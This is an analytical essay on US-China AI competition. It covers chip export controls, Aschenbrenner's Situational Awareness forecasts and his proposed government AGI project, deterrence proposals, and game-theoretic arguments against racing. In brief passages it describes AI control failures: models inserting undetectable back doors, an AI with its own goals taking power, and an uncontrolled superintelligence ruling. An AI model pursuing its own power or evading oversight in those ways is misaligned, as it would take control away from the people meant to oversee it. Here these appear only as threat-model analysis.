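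RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), like Amodei, defended the controls after DeepSeek's success that year. It conceded that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, but argued that the American advantage was in the total number of chips, which the United States could use to transform its economy as well as to train models. This defence has little to do with safety. It also gives up the claim that controls keep Chinese laboratories well behind, and the argument that controls buy time depends on that claim.

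Smuggling was a more practical concern. City Journal reported that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated smuggling supplied about 10%, and perhaps as much as 40%, of China's AI training capacity in 2024. Using the Institute for Progress's projections for 2026, Astral Codex Ten calculated that smuggling at the usual rate would cut the American advantage in new compute from 31-fold to tenfold. By the formula above, that would shorten the American lead by about eight months if only training compute grew. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, has little money to stop smuggling. According to City Journal, the hardware seized in one smuggling case is typically worth more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

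Advocates asked for chips whose location can be verified. Astral Codex Ten describes location checks and outside safety audits as what safety advocates would ask for next, after the current transparency laws, and guesses that the two together would add about 1% to training costs. City Journal, a conservative magazine, also wants location checks. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says they could reduce smuggling to negligible levels and that Nvidia has reportedly built the capability already. Several bills in Congress would require them. The coalition is broad because the same device that catches smugglers could one day monitor a pause in AI development, though most members want it only for catching smugglers.

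Supporters also want to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, which American law on chip sales does not cover. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May, when Anthropic endorsed the aim. ChinaTalk's count suggests renting matters more than smuggling, since remote access was the largest of its four categories.

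Safety advocates' role in the GAIN AI Act is less clear. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out. Astral Codex Ten, citing the Washington Examiner, credits effective altruists in Washington with some of the strongest bills for preserving the American lead. The Examiner's evidence is weaker than that claim. It reported that Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow and did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

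The campaign against selling Nvidia's H200 to China failed. The chip was almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best China could previously buy with a licence. On 7 December 2025 the Institute for Progress published an estimate that unlimited H200 sales could reduce the American advantage in new compute from at least 21-fold to as little as 1.2-fold. Shortly afterwards, news came that the Commerce Department would allow the sales. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) describes how in January the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences and began reviewing applications case by case.

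Supporters of controls then argued about how many chips to allow. Carnegie had said in December that the important question was whether China got a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million. In March, the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the new rule could allow up to one million, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make that year. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* objects that the current controls do not protect America's relative advantage in compute. A cap on total compute would suit safety advocates better than a ban on particular chip models, because China's lag depends on total compute and it can make up for weaker chips by buying more.

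### Hostility, self-sufficiency and leverage

Some of the harshest criticism of chip controls comes from effective altruists, who call them a declaration of hostility and say that nobody who wanted to prevent an arms race could choose a worse policy. The Cairo Review argues that the controls have blocked work on international safety rules, which cannot succeed without China, and have helped create the race they were meant to win. It also argues that they could endanger Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, because Beijing might act against the island if it believed that American companies were close to AGI and that China could not get the same chips.

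Supporters of controls reply that the rivalry is older than October 2022 and that talks continue despite it. Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 while controls were still in force, but Washington had already loosened them, so the agreement is weak evidence either way. Part of the harm to cooperation comes from a different policy. The Cairo Review notes that the United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences. An advocate could oppose the blacklisting and still support chip controls.

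Critics also say controls push China to do without American technology. The Cairo Review reports that even Eric Schmidt, who led the commission that called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, now more or less admits that the controls have accelerated China's progress. Harithas describes a Huawei plan to remove American components from the entire chip supply chain, and reports that the company is testing a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that China cannot buy.

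Supporters of the controls usually reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. Beijing began its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls. It has also banned imports of the H20, which suggests that it values its own industry above a steady supply of weaker American chips. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American sales would add to China's supply without replacing domestic production.

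These replies show that selling chips would not stop China from building its own. Controls may still have made it try harder, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's chip programme will take a decade or more to pay off. If AGI comes within a few years, controls will have worked in time, but if it takes twenty, they may have encouraged China to build an industry that no later American government can cut off.

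Another objection is that controls reduce what China would lose by racing. A country that relies on American chips risks losing them if it ignores a warning or breaks an agreement. Once it has lost them, it has less reason to hold back. Supporters can answer that Washington can bargain with the controls by offering to lift them. The Cairo Review suggests starting with chips for running models, as a confidence-building measure. But such an offer is credible only if American officials are willing to make it. Since 2022, advocates who support controls as a safety measure have mostly asked for tighter ones, and have said much less about what China would have to do for the United States to relax them.

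## The case for a government AGI programme: the Situational Awareness essays

Chip controls slow China down but require nothing of American laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought this was far too little. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published on 4 June 2024, he argued that the US government would have to secure the laboratories' secrets and then bring the leading laboratories into a state-run programme to build AGI.

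Aschenbrenner came from inside the safety movement. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted his roots in effective altruism. He had worked at the FTX Future Fund, which made grants based on effective altruist principles until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022. He then spent a year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. He helped with an experiment that used GPT-2 to supervise the far stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. Under this supervision, GPT-4 performed better than GPT-2 but below its full ability.

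OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, retells his account that he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his forecasts. He does not call himself a "doomer". In *Superalignment*, one of the essays, he says that the problem of controlling superintelligence can be solved and that he has argued strongly against a pause.

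### AGI by 2027

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner makes his forecast by extrapolating three sources of progress, which he measures in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The compute used to train the best models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about the same factor each year. He calls the third source "unhobbling", meaning fixes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it work through a problem step by step or giving it tools.

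Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute, the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compared the improvement in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school pupil. For the four years to the end of 2027 he expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of 5, or 100,000-fold. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, the total is only 4. He seems to reach 5 by assuming a training cluster that costs over $100 billion, which he called plausible. His guess still looks reasonable, because Epoch AI's figures of fivefold yearly growth in training compute and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency give 4.7 orders of magnitude over four years.

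The harder step is from effective compute to ability. Aschenbrenner argues that another jump of the same size could take models from high-school level to PhD level, and that unhobbling would turn the chatbot into something like a remote colleague who can work alone on a project for weeks. By AGI he means a system that can do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He calls this "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and says the error bars are large, but later in the same essay he makes the stronger claim that "We are on course for AGI by 2027".

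Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that Aschenbrenner's claims of imminent AGI rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The comparison with schoolchildren is one of the weakest. Aschenbrenner calls it highly imperfect, and a model can beat experts at one task while failing at another that a child could do, so nobody can say how much ability five orders of magnitude will add. He also assumes that laboratories will get past the "data wall". Developers had already trained their models on much of the internet, and repeating the same text soon stops helping. Aschenbrenner thought progress might well stall there, but he expected synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to solve the problem.

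In his account, what follows AGI matters more than AGI itself. Once models can do AI research, laboratories can run millions of copies of them, which he thinks might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He calls this the intelligence explosion and expected it to end in superintelligence by 2030.

### A decisive edge, and how to lose it

*The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain how superintelligence would change the military balance. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could have the same effect, and a lead of months might be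 enough if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner responds that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop any remaining missiles. Fearon doubts this. Aschenbrenner also has to assume that whoever gets the designs first can build and field the weapons before the other side reacts. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of the science or what might slow things down, but says that no "godlike" advance is needed.

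Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet recognised the importance of AGI but would, and could then compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. By his estimate, China could already make chips that cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. In ten years it had also added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

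He worried most about theft. In *Lock Down the Labs* he estimates that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold, while the algorithms American laboratories were developing could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. Losing those algorithms would therefore undo far more than the controls achieve. He expected key breakthroughs to reach Beijing in 12 to 24 months. A finished model would be even easier to use, because it is only a large file. If China stole a model that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion even from far behind.

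The security he wanted resembles that of a weapons programme:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks and with the physical protection of a military base
- researchers who work in secure government-standard rooms, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave
- several people's approval before anyone can run code

Aschenbrenner accepted that such measures would slow research. He argued that the country would be better off moving at 90% of the pace and keeping all its secrets than moving at full pace and losing them, although no company would choose this unless its competitors did too. He doubted that private companies could hold off a determined Chinese effort even if they tried.

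### What the lead would pay for

Aschenbrenner connects safety to the lead. Developers now steer their models largely by having people rate answers, then training the models to give more answers like the highly rated ones. He expects this to fail once people cannot judge the output. For example, a human rater could not tell whether a million lines of code contained a back door if the model had written them in a programming language it had invented. Developers would normally find such problems gradually and fix them while the stakes were low. In an intelligence explosion, they might have less than a year between systems that current methods can control and systems that those methods cannot.

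Aschenbrenner's plan is to get the first slightly superhuman systems under control and then use them to help control their successors. To do this, a laboratory might have to delay its next training run by six months, or give a large part of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A laboratory with a two-year lead could do this, but Aschenbrenner says one with a two-month lead would have no margin and would almost certainly race. Amodei used nearly the same numbers eight months later.

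Aschenbrenner also saw a problem with this plan that Amodei mostly leaves to ordinary law. American laboratories compete with one another, and "no lab has demonstrated much of a willingness" to make large sacrifices for safety. A lead over China doesn't help safety if three companies in San Francisco use it up racing each other. If the government merged them into one programme, a single chain of command could decide to slow down. This is the best safety argument for a state programme, and people who cite him only on China tend to leave it out.

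Aschenbrenner dismissed an early treaty as fanciful. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argued, because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that cheated with a secret crash programme could gain everything. He preferred to wait until the United States was clearly winning, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted safety rules.

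### The Project

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project* he said this need not mean nationalisation. He imagined a relationship more like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, laboratories and the government. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. Close allies such as Britain and Japan would join under an arrangement modelled on Churchill and Roosevelt's secret wartime agreement to build the atomic bomb together.

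Besides security and safety, Aschenbrenner gives a constitutional reason for government control. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. Elected governments already control armies, and have long been restrained by courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders. He notes that the laboratories' own governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. This argument has nothing to do with China, and it depends on the legal and military restraints holding up while a president controls superintelligence. He wants the government in charge "regardless of the Administration", though he suggests that the Senate should confirm the programme's leading officials.

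The safety argument for the Project also has a weak point. Aschenbrenner says the person in charge will have to build AGI "fast", on a wartime footing, while holding off Chinese spies and sabotage. An official with those orders will find it hard to stop for six months over ambiguous test results. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident the government would be competent at this, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

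Aschenbrenner says all this is mainly a prediction of what will happen, whether or not people like it. *Against Aschenbrenner* disputes this and argues that the essays themselves make the dangerous race more likely. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his claims about the growth in compute, the arrival of AGI and its military importance, but denies that a government takeover follows. Aschenbrenner's own example of Boeing supports that objection, because the company built the B-29 bomber for the government and remained private.

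### Who took up the essays

It is hard to find a decision that the essays changed, although many people have said that they changed Washington. Axios summarised them within three weeks of publication, and Ivanka Trump, who held no office at the time, recommended them on social media that September. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a long study of how the government could secure an AGI programme, calls them an "influential manifesto" and cites her post. It also reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea reached the mainstream when Aschenbrenner published. This is good evidence that he spread the idea, but much weaker evidence that any official acted on it.

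Several policies that match the essays predate them. The October 2022 chip controls came 20 months earlier, and Aschenbrenner praised the controls as prescient. Eric Schmidt's national security commission made its recommendations on AI and chips in 2021. Aschenbrenner refers readers to an existing RAND report for advice on protecting models.

Others shared Aschenbrenner's alarm about laboratory security. Five days after he published the essays, The Washington Times (2024) reported on an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, which had interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described staff who took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm opposed AI safety legislation in California, as assuming that China already had full access to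 the American laboratories. Since Andreessen shared this fear with Aschenbrenner, a former alignment researcher, it could have reached Congress without the essays.

Aschenbrenner's contribution was probably to combine separate topics into one story. Officials had heard about Chinese espionage from security agencies, about chips from think tanks, and about superintelligence, if at all, from people who seemed eccentric. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and put dates on his predictions. That could have changed what people in Washington were willing to discuss, although that kind of influence is very difficult to document.

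### The Commission's "Manhattan Project"

The example people most often give is the bipartisan U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. On 19 November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, it published its annual report with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority.

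The timing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation and its comparison with the atomic bomb are consistent with Aschenbrenner's influence, but it does not name him. It defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, whereas he asks only whether a system can do an AI researcher's job. The Washington Times (2024) presented the aim as building AI that would surpass anything China had created. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, explained the reason to Reuters. In remarks quoted in the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, he said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is an old argument about technology in general, and a commission focused on competition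 with China had little need to get it from Aschenbrenner.

The recommendation also omits most of his reasons for wanting a programme, including securing the laboratories, using part of a lead to work on alignment, and settling who should command a superintelligence. If the commissioners did take the idea from him, they adopted the race argument without the safety reasoning. If they did not, the essays cannot be credited with their best-known success. Either way, the recommendation is poor evidence that the China framing led policymakers to consider caution, and Congress did not create the programme.

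### Deterrence in place of a crash programme

In March 2025, four months after the Commission's report, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued against such a project while accepting most of the security case for it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organised a public statement that treated AI as an extinction risk. Schmidt had led the 2021 commission, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The three agree with Aschenbrenner that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm all others, and they compare its advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs.

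Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with *Situational Awareness* about how China would respond. They argue that if a lead of months could let the United States disarm China for good, Beijing would have strong reason to stop an American crash programme before it succeeded. It could hack the data centres, sabotage their power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb them, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese programme. They call this mutual threat of sabotage "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists because large AI projects are easy to find and damage. They want states to recognise it and make it stable. Besides deterrence, they propose keeping dangerous AI and chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and using AI to strengthen the American economy and military.

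Aschenbrenner also saw this danger, writing that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous" and that the Project would have to defend its data centres against sabotage or outright attack. He takes this as one more reason to put the government in charge, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat it as a reason not to start. Their position is stronger on this point, because Aschenbrenner's argument gives Beijing reason to believe that losing would be permanent, and a government that believes this will not stand by for the two years the leader is meant to spend on safety.

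Deterrence has its own problems, however. A rival has to notice that a dangerous project is close to success, but an algorithmic breakthrough can happen inside a data centre without any change visible to satellites. There is also no agreed threshold for acting against a project, and a side that guesses wrongly may start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. The paper is still useful for the question of framing, since it shows that an adviser can describe AI entirely in terms of national security and still oppose racing for a monopoly. But it also recommends that the United States compete hard, and a hurried reader could take away only that.

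### How the forecasts have fared

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) judges Aschenbrenner's forecasts separately from his political writing. This is sensible because a correct forecast about compute does not prove that a state should run the laboratories. More than two years after the essays, the main forecasts stand roughly as follows.

| Forecast in June 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
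|---|---|
| Models beat PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 | Held, on written tests |
| AI investment reaches about $500 billion a year around 2026 | Roughly held |
| Alarming demonstrations, such as autonomous hacking, wake up officials | Partly held |
| Key secrets leak to China within 12 to 24 months | Cannot be checked |
| Open models fall a couple of years behind | Wrong so far |
| Models can do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027 | Open |
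| Government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open, with few signs of it |

Aschenbrenner's forecast about problem-solving came true fastest. He expected models to beat GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two. At the time, the best model scored about 60% and PhDs in the field about 80%. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored human experts on the test. o1 reasoned at length before answering, one of the unhobbling gains he had described. But he had left OpenAI only five months earlier and may have known that this work was under way, so the result is weaker evidence for extrapolating from trends than it appears.

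Aschenbrenner (2024) projected yearly AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion around 2026, $2 trillion around 2028 and $8 trillion around 2030. S&P Global (2026) puts the market for AI infrastructure at $337 billion in 2025, which is on or above that path, but his largest projections are for years still to come. S&P forecasts only $1.2 trillion for 2030, although it measures suppliers' revenue, which is narrower than all investment. Its forecast may prove low, since Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026 by Tom's Hardware's count, most of it connected with AI.

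The alarming demonstration came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which persuaded Amodei that binding rules had become possible. Aschenbrenner had predicted that such an event would shift opinion, but he expected it to lead to a government takeover.

Aschenbrenner's safety plan depends on a lead over China that the United States does not have. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and thought China was mostly copying. But DeepSeek matched the reasoning approach of o1 within about four months and published its own method, and the measured gaps are only about seven months for Chinese models and four for open ones. He could reply that the secrets must have leaked, as he warned. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can rule that out, but distillation and published research are simpler explanations.

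His predicted date for AGI is a year away. The leading laboratories say models already write much of their code, but people still set the research priorities and often have to step in on longer tasks. That is well short of his definition of AGI, but close enough that Kannegieter's 2024 objection to his timeline looks weaker now than it did then.

The government has not set up the Project, and the leading laboratories remain separate private companies. President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission gives scientists AI tools and government data and leaves the race to AGI to the companies.

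## The case against racing, made by other safety researchers

Many safety researchers share Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's fears about advanced AI but think that describing its development as a race with China makes the worst outcomes more likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country will avoid rules that might slow its own laboratories and will try to slow its competitors.

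Amodei only partly fits this definition, because he wants to slow China but also wants binding rules for American laboratories, including his own. The critics still think he made a mistake, because they object to the race framing as well as the policy. An official who believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest may ignore his call for rules.

### How expecting a race can start one

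Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments suspicious of each other and makes caution look like weakness. ÓhÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence and that American policy based on the belief that it was could provoke it to start.

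*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how AI laboratories used to talk about benefits for all of humanity, but over about two years they and their investors increasingly presented AI as a contest that one side must lose. That framing is tempting because it wins government support at home, but it also gives China a reason to join the race. If Washington responds to a supposed Chinese programme by spending more and cutting off chips, Beijing may conclude that the United States is seeking permanent dominance and speed up its own work. American officials would then take that acceleration as proof that they had been right.

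Governments have imagined races before. In the late 1950s American politicians and defence officials warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German atomic bomb, and it continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not close to building one. Some readers who agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts suspected something similar of *Situational Awareness*, which seemed to them written to bring about a government project by calling it inevitable.

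The best reply is that China's government would pay attention to AI even without American essays about it. In 2017 it published its plan to lead the field, and it can see how much American companies spend on data centres. If safety advocates had never mentioned China, the companies would still be competing, and Chinese officials would still have to decide how to respond.

This reply is a good answer to the idea that words alone cause a race, but a weaker answer to the narrower claim that Beijing would react differently to a state programme aimed at dominance than to companies competing for customers. Nobody has yet shown that American rhetoric, rather than American actions such as the chip controls, changed a particular Chinese decision.

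### Protecting one country or everyone

Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on the theory of securitization, in which an issue becomes a security matter only if an audience accepts the claim that it threatens survival. The number of deaths does not determine whether this happens. Futerman imagines a country whose coal plant near the border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if the same country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a real option.

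It also matters whether a threat is seen as facing one nation or all of humanity. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears studied ten attempts to persuade the great powers that something endangered all of humanity. The attempts at least partly succeeded on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. They failed when governments decided that the nation needed protection from other nations. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans had one, and the plan collapsed.

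Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner chose the story that usually leads to failure. He quotes an unnamed scholar who said Aschenbrenner "had a choice between making a large impact and making a positive one." He counts 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity", and notes that the essay presents China, more than AI itself, as the threat.

Futerman's best argument is against Aschenbrenner's plan to use the US lead over China for safety work. Washington would create the Project only if it accepted that beating China to AGI was a matter of survival, but to pause for six months it would have to stop acting on that belief while the same security agencies were in charge. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei explains how that change would come about.

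Another of Futerman's arguments is now less convincing. He suggested that AGI might cost so much that only a state could pay for it, in which case refusing to treat it as a national emergency would slow it down. Companies have since raised far more money than he allowed for, without a government AGI programme.

Sears's evidence is also less decisive than Futerman suggests. It covers only ten cases, one of which is AI. Intense rivalry could have caused both the national-security language and the failure to cooperate, so changing the language might have achieved little. The cases where cooperation succeeded are mixed too. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme, which is the kind of cheating Aschenbrenner expects with AI. Both superpowers backed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons partly because they wanted to keep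 other countries from getting the bomb, which suggests national interest can sometimes support restraint.

Futerman admits that it may be easier to persuade governments to treat superintelligence as a national threat than as a threat to everyone. An advocate could therefore reply that using the national-threat framing is better than not being heard at all. But that depends on officials also hearing the warning about loss of control, and the Commission's proposed "Manhattan Project-like program" suggests that they may hear only the warning about China.

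### When the reasons for racing are reasons against it

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Futerman argue that the stakes that seem to justify the race also make it too dangerous to run. Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China would have a strong reason to attack before the Americans finished building it, which is the danger behind Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's case for deterrence. The winner would also hold enough power to threaten its own democracy.

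Rendall and colleagues add that AI could make war more likely even if nobody gains a decisive advantage. AI capability is harder for inspectors to measure than missile stockpiles, and the tests for it are often unreliable, so each side could believe that it would win a war. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, leaders who doubted it could be quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

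Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for racing as a game in which each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The table shows this game for the United States and China, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer holding back together (3 each) to racing together (2 each), but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

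Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth less than mutual restraint. Each country then does best by matching the other, and the problem becomes one of trust. Let N be the payoff when both hold back, U the payoff from racing alone, R the payoff when both race, and L the payoff from being left behind. If q is the chance that the other side races, racing is the better choice only when

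q > (N − U) / ((N − U) + (R − L))

If U falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold is 1/3. If the danger also cuts R from 2 to 1, the threshold rises to 1/2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is reliable, so these fractions are illustrations.

The formula supports the critics' claims that racing is no longer automatically the best choice, and that talk of a race does harm because it raises each government's estimate of q, the probability that its rival is racing. But it also supports the other side. If being left behind would be terrible, a fairly modest suspicion that the rival is racing is enough to justify racing, and neither government can see inside the other's data centres.

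The argument also does not address the most common view in Washington. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call something a race only if it has a finish line, which they define as an advantage that lets the winner dominate everyone else. They point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race. David Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology. He does not expect the winner to gain that kind of dominance, so he does not have to accept that China would go to war to prevent it. His version is less dangerous if he is right about the technology, but it still gives him a reason to oppose rules.

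### Losing control of the winning system

Rendall and colleagues think international relations scholars have mostly overlooked the worst outcome. A country with superintelligence might end the rivalry between states by ruling the rest, but only if it could control the system it had built. Otherwise the AI would rule, no matter which country had built it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rest their case on this fear alone. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

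- an AI with goals of its own takes power
- a person or group that controls AGI uses it to dominate everyone else
- a country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society collapses
- people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that do what they are told, until nobody is really in charge

These risks depend on different assumptions, so someone who thinks AI will be easy to control has answered only part of the case against racing. Some of these risks would also continue after AGI arrives, because the country that built it first would still have to avoid a war or a slow loss of control, perhaps with a rival close behind.

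Supporters of racing can reply that slowing down would also slow safety research. Researchers cannot easily tell whether methods that work on weak models will work on much stronger ones, and stronger models could do some of the safety research themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both planned to use AI this way. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that companies in a hurry will give safety researchers the resources they need. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which Aschenbrenner had joined, a fifth of the compute the company had secured, but reportedly never provided it. The company disbanded the team in 2024.

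Much of the remaining disagreement is about how bad Chinese control of AGI would be. Members of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, discussed this in November 2024 in a running thread, *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021). Michael Dickens argued that pushing for an arms race is wrong even if there is only a 5% chance that AI will be hard to control. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, another forum popular with safety researchers, replied that many effective altruists in AI policy think an AI with China's values would be about as bad as losing control. He did not share that view. Dickens found the view unreasonable, since China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good lives.

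A simple rule shows how much depends on this. Let c be the harm from Chinese dominance as a fraction of the harm from losing control. Leaving aside the other costs of a race, racing is worth it only if

c × (fall in the chance that China dominates) > (rise in the chance of losing control)

If Chinese dominance would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, a race that cuts the chance of Chinese dominance by ten percentage points could justify up to ten points of extra risk of an AI catastrophe. If Chinese dominance would be a tenth as bad, the race could justify only one point. People who agree about how hard AI is to control can therefore still disagree about racing, and no experiment can settle how bad Chinese dominance would be by comparison.

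Amodei tries to avoid the trade-off. He has said he wishes the world had five to ten more years before AGI. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, slowing down would depend on him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rather than on the two governments, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out. This leaves out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and Chinese laboratories that are only months behind.

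Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules cost too little to matter, but agrees that the free world should develop advanced AI first. That defense of the rules would not satisfy Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think rushing causes much of the danger.

### Careless wording

Safety organisations have sometimes used the framing without meaning to argue for it. In August 2023 the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, wrote that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access". Its examples were smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry. An AI safety researcher wrote to the Center to ask who "China" referred to in that sentence. Smugglers, companies that buy legal chips, and officials who finance factories do not share a single plan.

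The researcher had the same complaint about "the US". Google and Microsoft compete with each other for chips more directly than either does with Alibaba, and Nvidia, an American company, had designed chips to stay just within US government limits so it could keep selling to China. He feared that readers who repeatedly see the two countries described as two players will come to think in terms of us and them, and will miss agreements that could help both sides.

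Other forum members replied that the shorthand has some basis. Companies pay taxes, hire people and obey laws in their home countries, and governments had shaped the chip industry for decades. Taiwan's government, for example, provided about half of TSMC's initial funding. The researcher answered that governments had still done little to steer AI itself. That answer is harder to defend in 2026, when the US government decides case by case which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy.

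His advice is still easy to follow, since a writer can usually name the company or ministry that did something. The word "race" is harder to replace. Helen Toner of CSET calls it a misleading metaphor, partly because there is no clear finish line, a reason Anthropic later gave too. But loose wording is poor evidence of what an organisation wants. Nineteen months after the newsletter, Hendrycks co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued against an American crash programme.

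### The quarrel over responsibility

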